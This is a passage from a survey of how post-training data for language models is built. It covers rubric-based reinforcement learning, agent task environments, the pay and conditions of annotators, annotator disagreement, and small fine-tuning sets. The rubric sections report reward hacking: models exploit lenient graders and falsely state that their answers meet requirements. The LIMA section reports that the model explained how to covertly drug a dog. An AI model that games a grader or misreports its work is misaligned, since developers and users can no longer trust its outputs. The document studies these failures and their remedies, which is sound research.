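| RL, physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| RL, model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The rubrics the model wrote did as well as the physicians', but only when the model could see a good answer. An expert may therefore contribute as much by writing an answer as by writing the criteria. In another experiment, rubrics written for each prompt did better than a single list of general criteria used for all of them.

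### How models exploit loose criteria

Adding up points lets an answer make up for a serious failure with easy successes, a weakness that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes. Take an invented rubric for a parent who asks how much paracetamol to give a feverish child, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues use for essential (1.0), important (0.7) and optional (0.3) criteria and for pitfalls to avoid (0.9):

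| Criterion | Weight | Long answer, wrong dose | Short answer, right dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the correct dose | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Says how long to wait between doses | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Says when to call a doctor | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Explains how to measure the liquid | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Suggests giving the child plenty to drink | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Does not recommend aspirin | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
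| **Score** | | **2.9/3.9 = 0.74** | **1.9/3.9 = 0.49** |

RL would favour the long answer with the dangerous mistake. One remedy is to group criteria so that an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group.

The grader can also make mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared several graders with the majority vote of three leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic:

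| Grader | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrongly passed, medicine | Wrongly passed, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% |

They then trained a Qwen2.5 model with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. At regular intervals they measured the share of criteria newly passed by the grader that all three leading models rejected. This share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to grade answers in training and to judge the final models, so some of their gains may come from exploiting the grader.

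Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly passed criteria into three types of roughly equal size. The examples are invented:

- **Half an answer.** The criterion requires the dose and the interval between doses, and the answer gives only the dose.
- **Something unsaid.** The criterion requires a reason to avoid aspirin, and the answer gives none, but the grader fills it in.
- **The right topic.** The criterion requires a particular dose, and the answer discusses dosage in general.

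Both graders made each type of mistake in similar proportions, although the weaker one made about seven times as many mistakes overall. Splitting a compound criterion in two would address the first type, and including the correct dose in the criterion would help with the third.

A better grader cannot fix a rubric that leaves things out. After a model was trained with GPT-OSS-120B on medical prompts, the three leading models rated its answers above the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric. Without the rubric, they rated the original model's answers higher on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to mistakes or things it should leave out. Listing what a good answer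 contains is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. The researchers acknowledge that this pattern does not prove the imbalance caused the decline.

Training on rubrics can make answers shorter. In a small experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), with 402 prompts and experts' criteria, the average answer shrank by a third. The grading for the whole run cost about $12. The largest gains were still in style, phrasing and format.

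A model can also mislead the grader by writing that it has done the work. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model increasingly wrote that its answer met the requirements, even when the derivation or explanation the user had asked for was missing. Late in one run, for 41.2% of prompts, all eight answers received full marks, so the rubric could no longer separate good answers from bad ones on those prompts. When regrading the answers, the researchers required the grader to quote the text that met each criterion.

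### Task environments for agents

An agent is a model that works through a task by taking actions, such as searching a database or editing a file. Its prompt needs a small artificial world in which the actions have effects. An invented task in an online shop might contain:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Files and data | The shop's orders and customers, and a document with its returns policy |
| Tools | Search orders, read a document, issue a refund, send a message |
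| Goal | "Refund the customer whose graphics card arrived broken, if our policy allows it." |
| Limit | At most 40 actions |
| Check | A program that compares the database before and after |

The software must also restore the original data after each attempt, or the refund would already be made when the second attempt starts. The check can use a program, a rubric, or both. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) hides the checks and a planned solution from the agent.

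CoreCraft, an environment from Surge AI, simulates a retailer of computer parts. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) lists more than 2,500 records of 14 types, such as orders, warranties and support tickets, and 23 tools. The data is deliberately untidy, with incomplete records, conflicting times and search results that are cut off without warning. An agent that searches for "Vortex Labs" finds nothing because the records spell the brand "VortexLabs", so it has to try another spelling.

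Experts write CoreCraft's rubrics, but models now do much of the task construction elsewhere. For *CrossEnv* (2026), a coding agent writes and tests any missing tools. The system then finds a sequence of actions that achieves the objective and writes the instruction from that sequence. To validate the task, it resets the data, repeats the actions to confirm that they pass the check, and has an agent make five independent attempts. According to *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), SWE-smith turns existing code repositories into tasks, so nobody has to invent the files.

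Every check should at least fail on the starting data and pass on a correct final state, as *UI-Mate* (2026) requires. This isn't sufficient, because a check that looks only for a refund on the right order would meet the requirement but also pass an agent that refunded every customer. *UI-Mate* therefore tests and repairs the checks in a separate stage.

Published numbers are hard to compare because some papers count tasks and others count environments, each of which may hold many tasks. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* reports 16,665 tasks. The technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports "thousands of environments", and *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model for scientific work, refers to "a large collection".

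Training in a single detailed environment can teach a model skills that carry over to other work. Mehta and colleagues report that one pass through CoreCraft's training tasks raised the open model GLM 4.6's score from 25.4% to 36.8% on CoreCraft tasks it had not seen. Its score also rose from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon, which tests very different jobs, such as managing servers and grading coursework.

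## The annotators and whose judgments they record

Developers hire crowd workers through websites such as Prolific for short tasks, such as simple comparisons, which only require someone who can read two answers. Writing a rubric requires knowledge of the profession, so developers contract professionals for it through data companies such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Handshake.

### Finding and testing people

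OpenAI tested InstructGPT's 40 or so annotators by comparing their judgments with those of its own researchers. Companies that need thousands of people at short notice automate the first steps of hiring. Josh Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 workers for *You Could Be Next*, an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine. One of them, a former journalist he calls Katya, followed an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour to Mercor's website, where an AI interviewer named Melvin questioned her on camera about her résumé. Before starting work, she had to pass a background check and install monitoring software.

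Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work for it each week, and Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 graduates. Surge AI advertises that its annotators include Supreme Court litigators. Handshake, a job site for people early in their careers, began steering its users towards annotation work in 2025. Automated interviews cost almost nothing, so companies can interview far more people than they need. One applicant, Katya, applied for dozens of projects and got three. The Rainforest Journalism Fund describes a similar pattern at Mindrift, part of the data company Toloka, which posted thousands of jobs for skilled tutors without promising any work.

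The people who accept such terms are unrepresentative of their professions. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, employees with a second job in the evenings, and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

### Briefing and checking them

Workers on these projects seldom know whose model they are training. Managers use codenames and refer only to "the client". Some workers write prompts and rubrics, others write the ideal answer, and others grade. In what Mercor calls world-building, a team of bankers or lawyers plays the staff of an invented company and writes a hundred or more documents for it. One such company was a mining business considering a move into data centres. A second team then uses the documents to write tasks that a model fails.

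Several workers told Dzieza that inexperienced managers gave them contradictory instructions, despite the advice in Mercor's own guide. One who asked for guidance received a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes, with the words "Use your judgment".

Researchers who publish datasets say more about their checks. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta built Community Alignment, a large public set of comparisons. Every annotator went through training and attention tests, and auditors read the reasons annotators gave for their choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports discarding 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete answer pairs, failed attention checks or other odd behaviour. Attention checks don't catch annotators who read carefully but misunderstand the task.

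### What the work pays

Pay rates vary widely, even for similar work. The table includes both research and commercial projects. One of the research projects is PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. The commercial figures come from Dzieza; Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, which summarises a Bloomberg article; PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026); and AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board's daily count of advertised rates.

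| Date | Work | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | PRISM, crowd workers on Prolific | £9 |
| Published 2025 | Community Alignment, by country and education | $28–90 |
| November 2025 | Tagging Instagram videos for Meta, through Mercor | $21, then $16 |
| November 2025 | Mercor's advertised contract roles | $20–185 |
| November 2025 | Surge AI, startup chief executives and investors | Up to $1,000 |
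| October 2026 | Civil rights attorneys | $400 |
| December 4, 2026 | Law, medicine and finance, lowest- and highest-paying platforms | $24 and $300 |

The highest advertised rates are a poor guide to what people earn. Slashdot reports that Mercor pays its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, and Moneywise's *'Workers are treated like cattle'* puts the figure at more than $2 million. Spread over 30,000 people, that is roughly $350 to $470 each per week. A lawyer on $400 an hour would earn that in about an hour, so most people on the platform must work few hours, earn much lower rates, or both.

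### Working conditions and the companies' replies

Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza interviewed said that demands rose and pay fell as projects went on. In November 2025 Mercor ended the Meta project, which had about 5,000 people in its chat rooms, and invited thousands of them to do the same job for 24% less. The new rate was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote that Mercor would not actively hire in those states but people already on the project could continue.

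The monitoring software, Insightful, records activity to the second, and Mercor can deduct time the software counts as unproductive. A television producer said he switched it off and worked unpaid because he feared he would lose his place if he missed the target time. On Surge AI's platform, workers often learn they have lost their jobs when they log in and find no tasks. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists unpaid training, time pressure and unclear evaluation metrics among US data workers' complaints. A worker writing in The Spinoff in 2025 said the rate had fallen to $25 an hour, which applied for a set number of minutes before dropping to about $14 until the task timed out.

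Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, replied to Dzieza that "the nature of this is project based contract work", which can pause or end as clients' needs change. She attributed many complaints to workers who had expected a full-time job. Data companies say they need the monitoring to record hours accurately and stop cheating. Some of the instability comes from their clients. A developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry, buys a batch of data from chemists, and stops the project while it measures the effect. It may then want only organic chemists, or no more chemists.

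Lawyers had filed three class actions against Mercor in the six months before Dzieza's article. They argue that the company controls its workers so closely that they are employees, not contractors. Surge AI and Scale AI have faced similar suits, and Scale AI was settling.

Conditions like these could also affect the labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that people under sustained strain may prefer different answers, for example more validating ones, and that a reward model would learn this preference. The usual test would not detect the problem, because developers test a reward model on more labels from the same strained people. The paper argues only that this could happen and does not measure the size of the effect.

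### Annotators who use chatbots

Data companies forbid workers to use AI because they sell verified human work. A retail expert told Dzieza that she broke this rule when her target time fell from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half. Her job was to write requests that models would fail. She turned off the monitoring software Insightful, asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make her request unanswerable, and had another chatbot make the result sound more human.

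Employees of data companies describe screening for machine-written work as a constant battle, and one worker has admitted to submitting it. These accounts establish that the practice exists, but not how common it is. Counting the workers whom companies catch would miss anyone who disguised the text as she did.

The success of distillation shows that machine-written text can be as good for training as human-written text, but such text does harm when the buyer doesn't know a machine wrote it. A developer may pay for human comparisons to correct the biases of model judges, and instead receive a model judge's preferences labeled as a person's.

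### Does it matter who judges?

Several groups have deliberately recruited varied annotators and recorded who gave which judgment:

| Project | People | Countries | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 75, by birth | Talk to some of 21 models and rate the answers |
| Meta's survey | 15,000 | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | Choose among four answers to each of 20 prompts |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | The same five | Choose among four answers, 233,319 comparisons in all |
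| OpenAI's collective alignment | About 1,000 | 19 | Rank four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts |
| Ali and colleagues | 1,095 | US, Germany | Rate five answers on five qualities |

PRISM's participants first described their values in a survey. They then held about six conversations each, including two on controversial subjects and two on something important to them. They rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines on what makes an answer good. Kirk and colleagues found that the ranking of the models depended on whose ratings they counted. One of Google's models fell four places when they counted only Americans, and a small Mistral model rose seven places when they counted only participants from Africa.

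The PRISM researchers also simulated letting small groups choose one model for everybody. When 100 white Americans chose, average satisfaction in the whole US sample was higher than when a representative 100 chose, but non-white participants were worse off. No choice suited most people, since an American participant shown answers from the most popular model and three random others would pick the most popular model's answer only 45% of the time. The researchers compared existing models and did not train new ones. PRISM's sample leans towards white, Western and educated people, and all participants could write English.

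Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that recruiting varied people is not enough if the answers they see are all alike. Their survey used nationally representative samples and answers that researchers had written to express different values. One answer to someone "struggling with a loss", for instance, might draw on religious faith, while another might be secular. People's choices varied widely within every country. The 21 models tested, answering in English, nearly always leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and their range of answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. Only 15% of ordinary sets of four sampled answers included a traditional one.

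To fix this, the researchers asked one model for four answers at once "that represent diverse values", which raised that share to 60%. They then used PRISM's prompts to try to train models towards each kind of value. Models trained on ordinary answers barely changed, but those trained on the varied answers beat the original models in 70–90% of comparisons. GPT-4o, rather than people, labelled the pairs and scored the results, so the experiment tests whether a preference can be learned from the answers, not whether people liked the outcome. Community Alignment uses the varied answers, and 2,582 of its prompts have judgments from at least ten people.

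OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared public opinion with the Model Spec, the company's written rules for its models. Participants ranked a set of answers, and a reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Spec. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. OpenAI changed parts of the Spec as a result and rejected or postponed other proposals. The 80% figure partly reflects the ranking model, which had learned from human preferences and had to interpret vague rules. OpenAI also chose the prompts, and it did not show participants the final changes.

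*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of how the choice of annotators affects a model. Participants all rated answers from the same pool, about gender-related subjects. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. The researchers then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from each group. Models trained on liberals' ratings gained 5.0 percentage points more than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and the gap between models trained on women's and men's ratings was 3.4 points.

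These effects are modest, even on a subject chosen for its sensitivity, and agreement within each group was also low. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement about toxicity was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) offers some counter-evidence. In about 23,000 judgments of how to act in various situations, with ten people per situation, similar shares of people across nationalities, ages and genders chose an action that showed a given trait. A developer who balances an annotator pool by demographic group will therefore capture only part of the variation between individuals.

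### Why annotators disagree

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates disagreement that comes from mistakes or poor instructions, which it calls noise, from disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experience, which it calls signal. Each cause needs a different response. The examples are invented:

| Cause | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Error | One annotator misses a wrong date | Check the answer again |
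| Unclear instructions | The briefing doesn't say whether a rude but correct answer should win | Rewrite the briefing |
| Underspecified prompt | "Tell me about Mercury" could mean the planet or the metal | Add context, or reward a question back |
| Different tastes or values | Two people disagree on whether a eulogy should mention God | Record both views |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, measured how often such causes occur. They obtained the individual labels behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose creators had published only combined labels. Annotators clearly disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. The researchers read samples of these pairs and noted the causes, often more than one per pair:

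| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

In MultiPref, another 20% involved two different ways of refusing a request. Most disagreement in ordinary preference data is therefore about style and ambiguity. Mistakes explain a minority of cases, and deep moral conflict is rarer than the debate about values might suggest. Identifying the cause of a disagreement takes judgment, and the researchers agreed only moderately when they labelled the same pairs.

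People also disagree with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants chose again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that some apparent differences between people would disappear or reverse on another day.

### Length and confidence against accuracy

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general overview, lists the impression that longer answers are more helpful as a common error in preference data. In PRISM, longer answers scored higher even though the researchers told every model to keep to 50 words. Answers that had numbered points or ended in a question, such as an offer to say more, also scored higher. Refusals scored lower, as did answers with disclaimers such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", though by less. However, all the features the researchers tested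 explained only 6% of the variation in scores, and the study did not check whether the longer answers were also more accurate.

Annotators prefer longer answers on average, but length was also what they most often disagreed about in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. *Diverging Preferences* cites earlier work in which people's ratings of an answer's correctness matched their ratings of its overall quality almost perfectly. Annotators do care about accuracy, then, but they can't mark down a fluent, confident answer for an error they don't notice. Dzieza reports that by early 2025 this kind of grading had produced chatbots that were good at sounding smart but too unreliable to be useful, and that developers responded by turning to detailed rubrics from professionals. This account fits the explanation but doesn't separate the effect of confidence from other possible causes.

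### What a majority vote removes

Developers who collect several judgments of each pair often keep only the majority's choice, discarding votes that could help show whether the minority had different preferences or made mistakes. Suppose two groups of five annotators each compare a short and a detailed answer to ten prompts. In the first group, three people always choose the short answer because they prefer it, and two always choose the detailed one for the same reason. In the second, all five prefer short answers, but each clicks the wrong button 40% of the time.

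| Annotator | Stable difference: times short wins | Random error: times short wins |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 |
| Ben | 10 | 6 |
| Chen | 10 | 6 |
| Dita | 0 | 6 |
| Emeka | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Majority labels for short | 10 of 10 | About 7 of 10 |

The two groups have identical totals. Voting raises the share of correct labels in the second group from 60% to about 68%, but in the first group it discards Dita and Emeka's 20 consistent choices. Telling the groups apart requires a record of who chose what. A dataset with one anonymous judgment per pair keeps the 60–40 split, but the minority's choices look like noise.

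The pairwise loss turns these labels into a gap *d* between the scores of short and detailed answers. With all 50 individual labels, the best gap reproduces the split:

$$\sigma(d) = 0.6 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = \log\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

With the majority labels, the short answer always wins, so the gap keeps widening for as long as training runs. Even the smaller gap can nearly eliminate the answers the minority prefers once RL begins. If the penalty for moving away from the starting model has strength β, the ideal result of RL multiplies the odds of a short answer by *e*^(*d*/β), where *d* is the gap. With β = 0.1, the smaller gap gives a factor of about 58, so a model that began with even odds would write short answers 98% of the time.

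### Alternatives to one combined label

The right replacement for the vote depends on why the developer asked people for their judgments. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: they may extend the designers' own judgment, supply evidence about some fact, or have the authority to decide how the model should behave. An annotator who departs from the designers' wishes is mistaken in the first role, but in the third that annotator's view counts toward the decision. Coyne recommends splitting the task into separate questions and treating each according to its role, so questions about medical facts and preferred tone would go through different processes.

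Ali and colleagues reduced toxicity 53% more when they trained on every annotator's ratings than when they used majority votes. Keeping every rating also gave them about three times as many labels, which may account for part of the gain. *Diverging Preferences*, however, found that ordinary reward models favoured one answer about as strongly on contested pairs as on agreed ones, even after training on every label. A reward model that predicts a spread of scores instead of a single number distinguished contested pairs from agreed ones better. Developers can use such a model to identify contested prompts, but it doesn't determine what the assistant should answer. Keeping every rating also requires paying for several judgments per pair, and it preserves mistakes along with minority views.

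A developer can train a separate reward model for each group or each person, and *PRISM-X* (2026) uses PRISM's profiles for this kind of personalised training. But Ali and colleagues found low agreement within groups, so a model for women, for example, would still misrepresent many women. A model for each person needs plenty of data from that person, and PRISM's median participant supplied only six conversations, compared with 26 in Community Alignment. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that before personalising, developers should establish that the annotators have stable preferences to learn.

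Asking a model to answer as a member of a missing group is cheaper than recruiting annotators from that group, but it can make the model's judgments less like theirs. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), instruction-tuned judges agreed less with Black annotators when told to answer as a Black annotator than when given no identity. The effect was largest for judgments of offensiveness.

Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaces individual judgments with written rules that anyone can read, and *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) draws such rules from the public. Ali and colleagues object that fixing principles in advance overlooks disagreement and may impose a narrow set of values. Broad rules also need an interpreter, as OpenAI's ranking model showed.

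In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) tried more specific rules, using the criteria that participants in OpenAI's survey had written and rated for each prompt. About 15,000 criteria remained after cleaning. The full set includes criteria that conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another wanted the Islamic context. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt, and it leaves out both of those. In a follow-up with 982 people, both versions predicted an individual's choice between two new answers a little over 60% of the time. They matched the group's combined ranking on about three quarters of pairs, so even criteria written by the public predicted the combined ranking better than individual choices. Hitzig and colleagues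 acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

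## How many examples are needed

Published post-training sets range from a single prompt to about three million demonstrations. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used 1,000 demonstrations to turn a base model into an assistant. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used about as many to improve mathematical reasoning. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) built up to 1.2 million reasoning examples. The table also includes *Puro-2B* (2026), on a model built for about $5,000, and the mixture from *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, which contains a small expert-written collection called NADA.

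| Stage | Year | Model or dataset | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2022 | InstructGPT | 12,725 demonstrations |
| SFT | 2023 | LIMA | 1,000 demonstrations |
| SFT | 2023 | Llama 2 | 27,540 demonstrations |
| SFT | 2025 | s1 | 1,000 demonstrations |
| SFT | 2025 | LIMO | 817 demonstrations |
| SFT | 2025 | OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million demonstrations, 16 per question |
| SFT | 2025 | Olmo 3 Think 7B | 2,268,468 demonstrations |
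| SFT | 2026 | Puro-2B, one experiment | 264,612 conversations |
| SFT | 2026 | Mixture with NADA | 2.94 million demonstrations |
| Preferences | 2022 | InstructGPT | 33,207 prompts, each with a ranking |
| Preferences | 2023 | Llama 2 | 1.4 million comparisons |
| Preferences | 2024 | Tülu 3 | 271,000 prompts with judged answers |
| Preferences | 2025 | Olmo 3 Think | 200,000 pairs |
| Preferences | 2026 | Mixture with NADA | 195,000 pairs |
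| RL | 2022 | InstructGPT | 31,144 prompts |
| RL | 2025 | Olmo 3 Think | 104,869 prompts |
| RL | 2026 | *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* | 16,665 tasks |

Dataset sizes are hard to compare because papers count different things. The 1.2 million demonstrations in OpenThoughts3, for example, cover only about 75,000 questions. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) describes an RL dataset, DAPO, that stores every prompt 100 times, so a file with about 1.7 million rows has only 17,391 different prompts. The paper also compares SFT and RL on equal amounts of data. Its SFT set has about 10,000 examples when matched on the number of prompts the model could solve, and 39,623 when matched on the number of correct answers. Another paper gives two totals for the mixture with NADA, 2.94 million demonstrations in the main text and 3,007,676 in the list of training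 settings.

### LIMA's thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues trained the 65-billion-parameter base version of Meta's LLaMA on demonstrations, without preference pairs or reinforcement learning. They wanted varied prompts but answers in a consistent style.

| Source | Examples | Mean answer length (tokens) | How the researchers chose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 | High-scoring questions with a well-rated top answer |
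| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 | The same |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 | Articles sampled across 19 categories |
| Reddit writing prompts | 150 | 274 | By hand, from the most popular posts |
| *Super-NaturalInstructions* | 50 | 92 | One example from each of 50 writing tasks |
| The researchers themselves | 200 | 334 | Their own prompts and answers |

A thousand examples is less of a reduction than it sounds. The answers total about 685,000 tokens, slightly more than all of InstructGPT's demonstrations combined, most of which were only a few words long. Stack Exchange users and wikiHow's moderators had also done much of the selection already, the users by voting on answers and the moderators by reviewing more than 240,000 articles.

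Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of five other models. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, 65% of the time. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Claude and 43% against GPT-4, whose answer they preferred in the other 57% of cases. LIMA also beat a LLaMA model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. The researchers graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves and found 25 excellent, 19 acceptable and 6 that failed to do what the prompt asked.

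The test somewhat favoured LIMA. A second group of LIMA's own researchers wrote 230 of the 300 prompts, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups had been in close contact.

To find out what mattered most, they trained a smaller LLaMA on sets of 2,000 examples and had ChatGPT grade its answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6:

- **Variety.** Training on Stack Exchange worked better than training on wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. The two sources differ in other ways too, so variety may not be the whole explanation.
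- **Quality.** Stack Exchange answers that had passed the filters for quality and style gave a score half a point higher than unfiltered ones.
- **Quantity.** Increasing the number of filtered Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold brought no improvement.

People usually cite the last result, but all the extra examples came from the same forums, so it shows only that more of the same kind of data did not help. New kinds of prompts might have helped. A general helpfulness grade may also miss improvements in correctness on hard problems.

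LIMA's training data had only single-turn conversations, and the model failed 15 times in 42 turns across ten test conversations. After the researchers added 30 dialogues and trained it again, it failed once in 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%.

The case for small sets is weaker on safety. Only 13 of LIMA's training examples showed the model how to decline a request. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. When a user wanted to drug a neighbour's barking dog without anyone noticing, LIMA explained how to do it with an antihistamine. Zhou and colleagues add that LIMA is less robust than commercial products, and that writing such careful examples is difficult to scale up.

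### Reasoning from a thousand problems, or one

Two years later, two groups tried the same approach on mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues collected questions from 16 sources and had a Google Gemini model write a reasoning trace and answer for each. They then reduced the collection in stages:

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Initial collection | 59,029 |
| Remove questions on which the Gemini service returned errors | 54,116 |
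| Remove badly formatted examples | 51,581 |
| Remove questions that either of two Qwen2.5 models could solve | 24,496 |
| Choose questions across 50 subjects, mostly favouring long traces | 1,000 |

Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the final set took 26 minutes on 16 processors. The model's score on AIME 2024, a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. It reached 56.7% when software stopped the model from finishing early and added the word "Wait" to make it continue reasoning. Only 53.6% of the answers in the training set were correct.

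The researchers compared their selection with other ways of using the same collection:

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 chosen only for variety | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| The chosen 1,000 | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,029 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

MATH500 contains easier competition problems, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions. Training on the full collection took 56 times as much computing as training on the chosen thousand examples and did little better. But AIME has only 30 questions, and the 95% confidence interval for the full collection's result runs from 13 points worse than the chosen thousand to 20 points better, so the experiment cannot rule out a substantial benefit from the other 58,000 examples. There is stronger evidence that the choice of examples matters, since training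 on examples chosen only for variety gave clearly worse results on AIME.

Ye and colleagues selected even more heavily, keeping 817 problems from tens of millions. They removed problems that a small mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, then kept only those on which much stronger models often failed. They collected solutions by people and models and chose those with explanations of the difficult steps and checks of the work. The same Qwen2.5 model, trained on these solutions, scored 57.1% on AIME 2024 and 94.8% on MATH500.

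They also trained the model on two much larger public sets. The table gives averages over ten tests:

| Training set | Examples | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 49.9 |
| NuminaMath | 100,000 | 32.3 |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 58.3 |
| LIMO | 817 | 72.8 |

Training on NuminaMath made the model worse, which Ye and colleagues attribute to the dataset's uncurated solutions. Their comparison with OpenThoughts is less reliable. On AIME 2024, MATH500 and AMC 2023 (another school contest), the model they trained on OpenThoughts averaged 70.4, while LIMO averaged 81.3. But when Guha and colleagues trained a model of the same size on the 114,000 OpenThoughts examples, it averaged 83.7 on the same tests. Part of LIMO's advantage may therefore come from how Ye and colleagues trained or tested the OpenThoughts model.

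RL can work with even fewer prompts. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that RL with a verifier on one prompt can match RL on thousands. The model also improved in other subjects, and its test results kept rising after it had largely mastered the training prompt. RL on one prompt differs from SFT on one example because the model writes new answers to the prompt throughout training.

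### Whether pretraining explains it

All four groups offer much the same explanation. Zhou and colleagues propose that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training teaches it which style and format to use with people. They call this the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that their thousand examples "activate" a reasoning ability the model already had.

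If this is right, a small set should help only a model with suitable pretraining. Ye and colleagues tested this by training an older Qwen model of the same size and design on their 817 examples:

| Starting model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 32B | 10.0 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 57.1 | 94.8 |

Qwen2.5's pretraining data included more and better mathematics and code, so the result fits the explanation. However, both were chat models that their developer had already post-trained, and that post-training had also changed between versions. LIMO's 817 examples and s1's thousand were added after that earlier training, whereas LIMA's thousand were all the post-training its base model received.

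Test questions in the pretraining data could produce a similar pattern. Ettinger and colleagues warn that most research on RL with verifiers uses models whose pretraining data outsiders cannot inspect. They note that if that data includes the test questions, false rewards can raise scores as much as true ones. Ye and colleagues reduced this risk by adding recent Chinese exams to their tests of LIMO. On problems from a 2024 national mathematics competition, the model scored 75.4%, up from 27.3% before training, although the training set had no problems in Chinese. Test questions seen in pretraining are therefore unlikely to explain all of LIMO's improvement.

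The examples also seem to teach models how to work through a problem. Ye and colleagues took 500 of their problems and sorted the available solutions into five levels of quality. Models trained on the best solutions scored about 15 points higher on AIME than models trained on the worst, and wrote longer answers with more words such as "wait" and "maybe". A few hundred long examples could plausibly teach a model to check its work, but checking helps only if the model has learned enough mathematics to detect mistakes.

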